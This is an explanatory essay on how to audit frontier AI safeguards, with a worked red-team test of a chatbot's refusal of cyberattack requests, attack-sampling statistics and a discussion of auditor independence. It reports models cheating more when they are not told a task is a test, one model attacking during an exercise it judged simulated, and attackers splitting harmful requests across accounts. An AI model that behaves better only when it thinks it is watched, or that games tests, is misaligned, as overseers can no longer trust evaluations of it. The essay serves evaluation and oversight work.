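Finally, evaluators should test every fix with new attacks, because repairs can introduce new errors, as happened when SABRE's developers repaired their defense. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change, for example after a major model update.

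### A worked example

Suppose a developer makes this claim about its chatbot:

*Five experts who know how the safeguards work, with 80 hours each, will not find a method that lets an untrained customer get useful answers to more than 5 of 50 requests for help with attacking a hospital's computers.*

The claim covers methods that customers copy from experts, because an expert can post a jailbreak online for anyone to use. If the developer had claimed only that untrained people can't find a method themselves, an expert's success would not refute it.

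| Step | Developer | Attackers | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Writes the claim | Point out unclear terms | Publishes the claim and has specialists write 50 requests, which the developer doesn't see |
| Frozen system | Sets aside a copy of the model, filters and settings | Attack only that copy | Records a digital fingerprint of every file |
| Full knowledge | Hands over the design, the filters' code and all known weaknesses | Design attacks for these safeguards | Lists anything the developer withheld |
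| Budget | Supplies computing power | Log their hours and attempts | Stops the test after 80 hours each |
| Planted weakness | Builds a second copy with four flaws that the checker chose | Spend equal time on both copies without knowing which is which | Counts how many of the four flaws they find |
| Checking | Takes no part | Save their prompts and write instructions | Has untrained people follow the instructions, and specialists grade the answers |
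| Reply | Corrects facts and adds comments | Answer questions about their method | Decides what to change and publishes |
| Retest | Repairs the safeguards | Repeat the old attacks and look for new ones | Obtains 50 new requests and fingerprints the new version |

The planted flaws should be neither obvious nor impossible to find. The checker can start by running a standard list of jailbreaks and replacing any flaw the list exposes. Attackers shouldn't lose days of work to account bans. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling attackers when the system would have banned them, and adding the hours a separate team needed to get around a ban to the attackers' recorded time.

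Suppose the attackers find three of the four planted flaws, so they are competent but can still miss flaws. On the real system, they report a method that works for 14 requests. The untrained testers reproduce 11 of these, and the specialists judge two of the 11 answers useless. That leaves nine useful answers, so the claim is false.

The developer replies that one answer only repeats text the attackers had put in the prompt. The checker agrees and lowers the count to eight. The developer also objects that another answer is in textbooks. The checker still counts that one, because the claim made no exception for public information, and prints the objection next to the result.

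The developer then improves the filters, and all eight old attacks fail, but this is only a static test. With another 80 hours each, the attackers find a new method that works for six of the 50 new requests, still one too many. After another repair, their best method works for three. The checker can now report that the third version met the claim against this team. The report should include all three rounds, since a developer that could retest in private until it passed might eventually pass by luck. It should also give the share of legitimate requests that each version refused.

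### What do 300 failed attacks show?

A developer might prefer a cheaper test in which someone tries 300 attack prompts and none works. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that all 300 fail is:

(1 − p)^300

If p is 1 percent, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. A failure rate of 1 percent or more would produce such a clean result less than one time in twenty, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the safeguard's failure rate is below 1 percent.

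The estimate of "below 1 percent" holds only for new attacks drawn in the same way as the 300. Suppose one in a thousand possible approaches always gets past the safeguard. A tester who picks 300 approaches at random has a 74 percent chance of missing every one that works. An adaptive attacker keeps looking until they find one, then keeps using it. From then on, the safeguard fails against that attacker every time, even though the tester's estimate was correct for random attacks.

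The attempts may not be independent either. If the 300 prompts are 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and all rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively made ten attempts. The upper limit is then about 26 percent.

Repeated attempts also matter. Even if the true failure rate is 1 percent per attempt, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

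### Models that recognize tests

Unlike an image classifier, a frontier model may behave differently when someone is testing it. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behavior, but Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity found that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behavior.

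In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), measured the effect on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, but other evaluators could easily add such a comparison to their own tests.

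Bad behavior in a test is still informative. In replays of the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) therefore advises evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. Good behavior is harder to interpret because, as Apollo Research warns, a deceptive model could act differently after release.

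In the hospital example, this matters most if the safeguard depends on the chatbot's own refusals. When a request looks like a test, the chatbot might refuse it but would otherwise answer, which would make the safeguard look stronger than it is. A separate filter that only classifies text is less likely to have this problem.

### Harm has no precise definition

The 8/255 bound gave attackers and defenders of image classifiers a simple rule for which attacks counted. Rando and colleagues see no equivalent for harmful text. As a partial solution, Clymer and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with the one the same model gives without safeguards. A score of 0 means the answer is no help, and 1 means it is as helpful as the one given without safeguards. Graders then only have to judge how much help the safeguards removed, though they may still disagree about that.

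Grading one answer at a time can also miss an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and asks them from several accounts. Brundage and colleagues note that few outside assessments cover this kind of attack. Evaluators who want to test for it need ordinary accounts, because special treatment from the developer would invalidate the test.

### When does secrecy help?

Published attacks on research classifiers rarely put anyone in danger, but criminals can use a working jailbreak until the developer fixes it. UK AISI summarizes a Canadian government institute's proposal for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and methods but withhold dangerous data and jailbreak details.

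Secrecy can also make an attack less likely to work. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied attackers who cannot inspect or query an image classifier, so they have to make their adversarial examples on a substitute model. The defender chooses whether to use a model trained to resist attacks, and the attacker chooses whether to use a substitute trained that way.

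In tests of nine attacks on 181 models, attacks were more effective on average when the attacker's substitute model was the same type as the target, ordinary or defended. Against ordinary CIFAR-10 models, ordinary substitutes lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points more than the best defended substitute did. Against defended models, even the least effective defended substitute lowered accuracy by about 5 points more than the ordinary ones did. On ImageNet, the gaps were 25 and 2 points. An attacker who knows whether the target is defended can choose the matching type instead of guessing and sometimes getting it wrong.

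This advantage may not help frontier developers much. They usually announce that their models have safeguards, so attackers don't have to guess. The gaps were also much smaller for defended models. And Fenaux and colleagues assume that limits on queries will stop attackers who learn by trial and error, but chatbot customers can normally send many messages.

Evaluators can study the safeguards under a confidentiality agreement, so none of this is a reason to withhold the details from them. They can also report results for attackers with and without inside knowledge, as Nasr and colleagues did for MELON, a defense that secrecy helped only a little.

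### Testing abilities and motives

Many evaluations of frontier models don't test safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. The document deals mainly with capability tests, which measure how well a model performs a task. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) and advice on interpreting results.

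Most of the eight precautions also suit capability tests. If a developer claims that its model can't carry out a certain cyberattack, one valid success refutes the claim. An evaluator who uses poor prompts may wrongly conclude that the model is harmless, just as a weak attack makes a defense look strong. The network therefore advises evaluators to try to bring out a model's full abilities and to record each change they make to the test. The developer's help is valuable because its staff know how to get the best performance from the model.

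Propensity tests differ more, because a single deception doesn't refute a developer's claim that its model rarely deceives people. An evaluator who rewrites a scenario until the model misbehaves learns that it can misbehave, but not how often it will. The rate in the UK AISI incident, nine of 43 runs (21 percent), applies to one hacking exercise with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. To estimate a rate for ordinary use, evaluators need a representative sample of ordinary situations. The calculation for 300 random attempts then applies, as long as the model doesn't detect the test and behave differently.

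### Cooperation or distance?

Working closely with a developer gives evaluators better access to the system and, as in joint papers, help from the people who built it. But Brundage and colleagues point out that access to future models depends on good relations with the developer, which could lead evaluators to soften their criticism.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes a compromise where an audit executive inside the company works with outside auditors. Different people would see different levels of sensitive information. This could give auditors access to material that a company would never send to outsiders. But Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough on their own.

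In the hospital example, the attackers work closely with the developer because they need to understand the safeguards, while the checker stays more distant from the developer. The attackers don't decide which successes count or what the report says. If they become too friendly with the developer's engineers and stop trying, their failure to find the planted flaws may reveal it.

But this takes two teams, and qualified people are scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized organizations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

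### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on an audit's results, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. They also want lead auditors to hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and people to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction. In some other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of its fees. With so few frontier developers, AI auditors might struggle to stay below such a limit.

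The same paper lists other possible funding sources, including insurers, funds run by regulators, an industry-wide levy and business customers in high-risk sectors. It doesn't recommend one because there is little evidence about how well they work, but calls for progress by the end of 2026. Several of its authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could benefit from greater demand for audits.

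Lawmakers have mostly let developers choose who evaluates them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several plans for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the state would license to check AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five such organizations, while a similar California bill failed. Under these plans, developers would typically select and pay their own verifier, so lenient verifiers might attract more business.

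The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this kind of funding to the credit ratings that banks and other issuers bought for their own securities before the 2008 financial crisis. One safeguard is to require that public members outnumber industry members on the board, as FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US brokers, does. But public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

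AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers lose money if they misjudge a developer's safety. This gives insurers a reason to want accurate tests of common, moderately expensive harms. The incentive is weaker for a catastrophe that costs far more than the policy covers, because the insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. Insurers also have few past AI disasters from which to estimate the risk.

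A common fund, with a public body assigning the evaluators, would more directly address developers choosing lenient evaluators. But paying evaluators differently doesn't guarantee them access. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research speed, yet it depended on the company for the evidence and for permission to publish it. Evaluators would also need a right of access that a developer can't withdraw after an unfavorable report.
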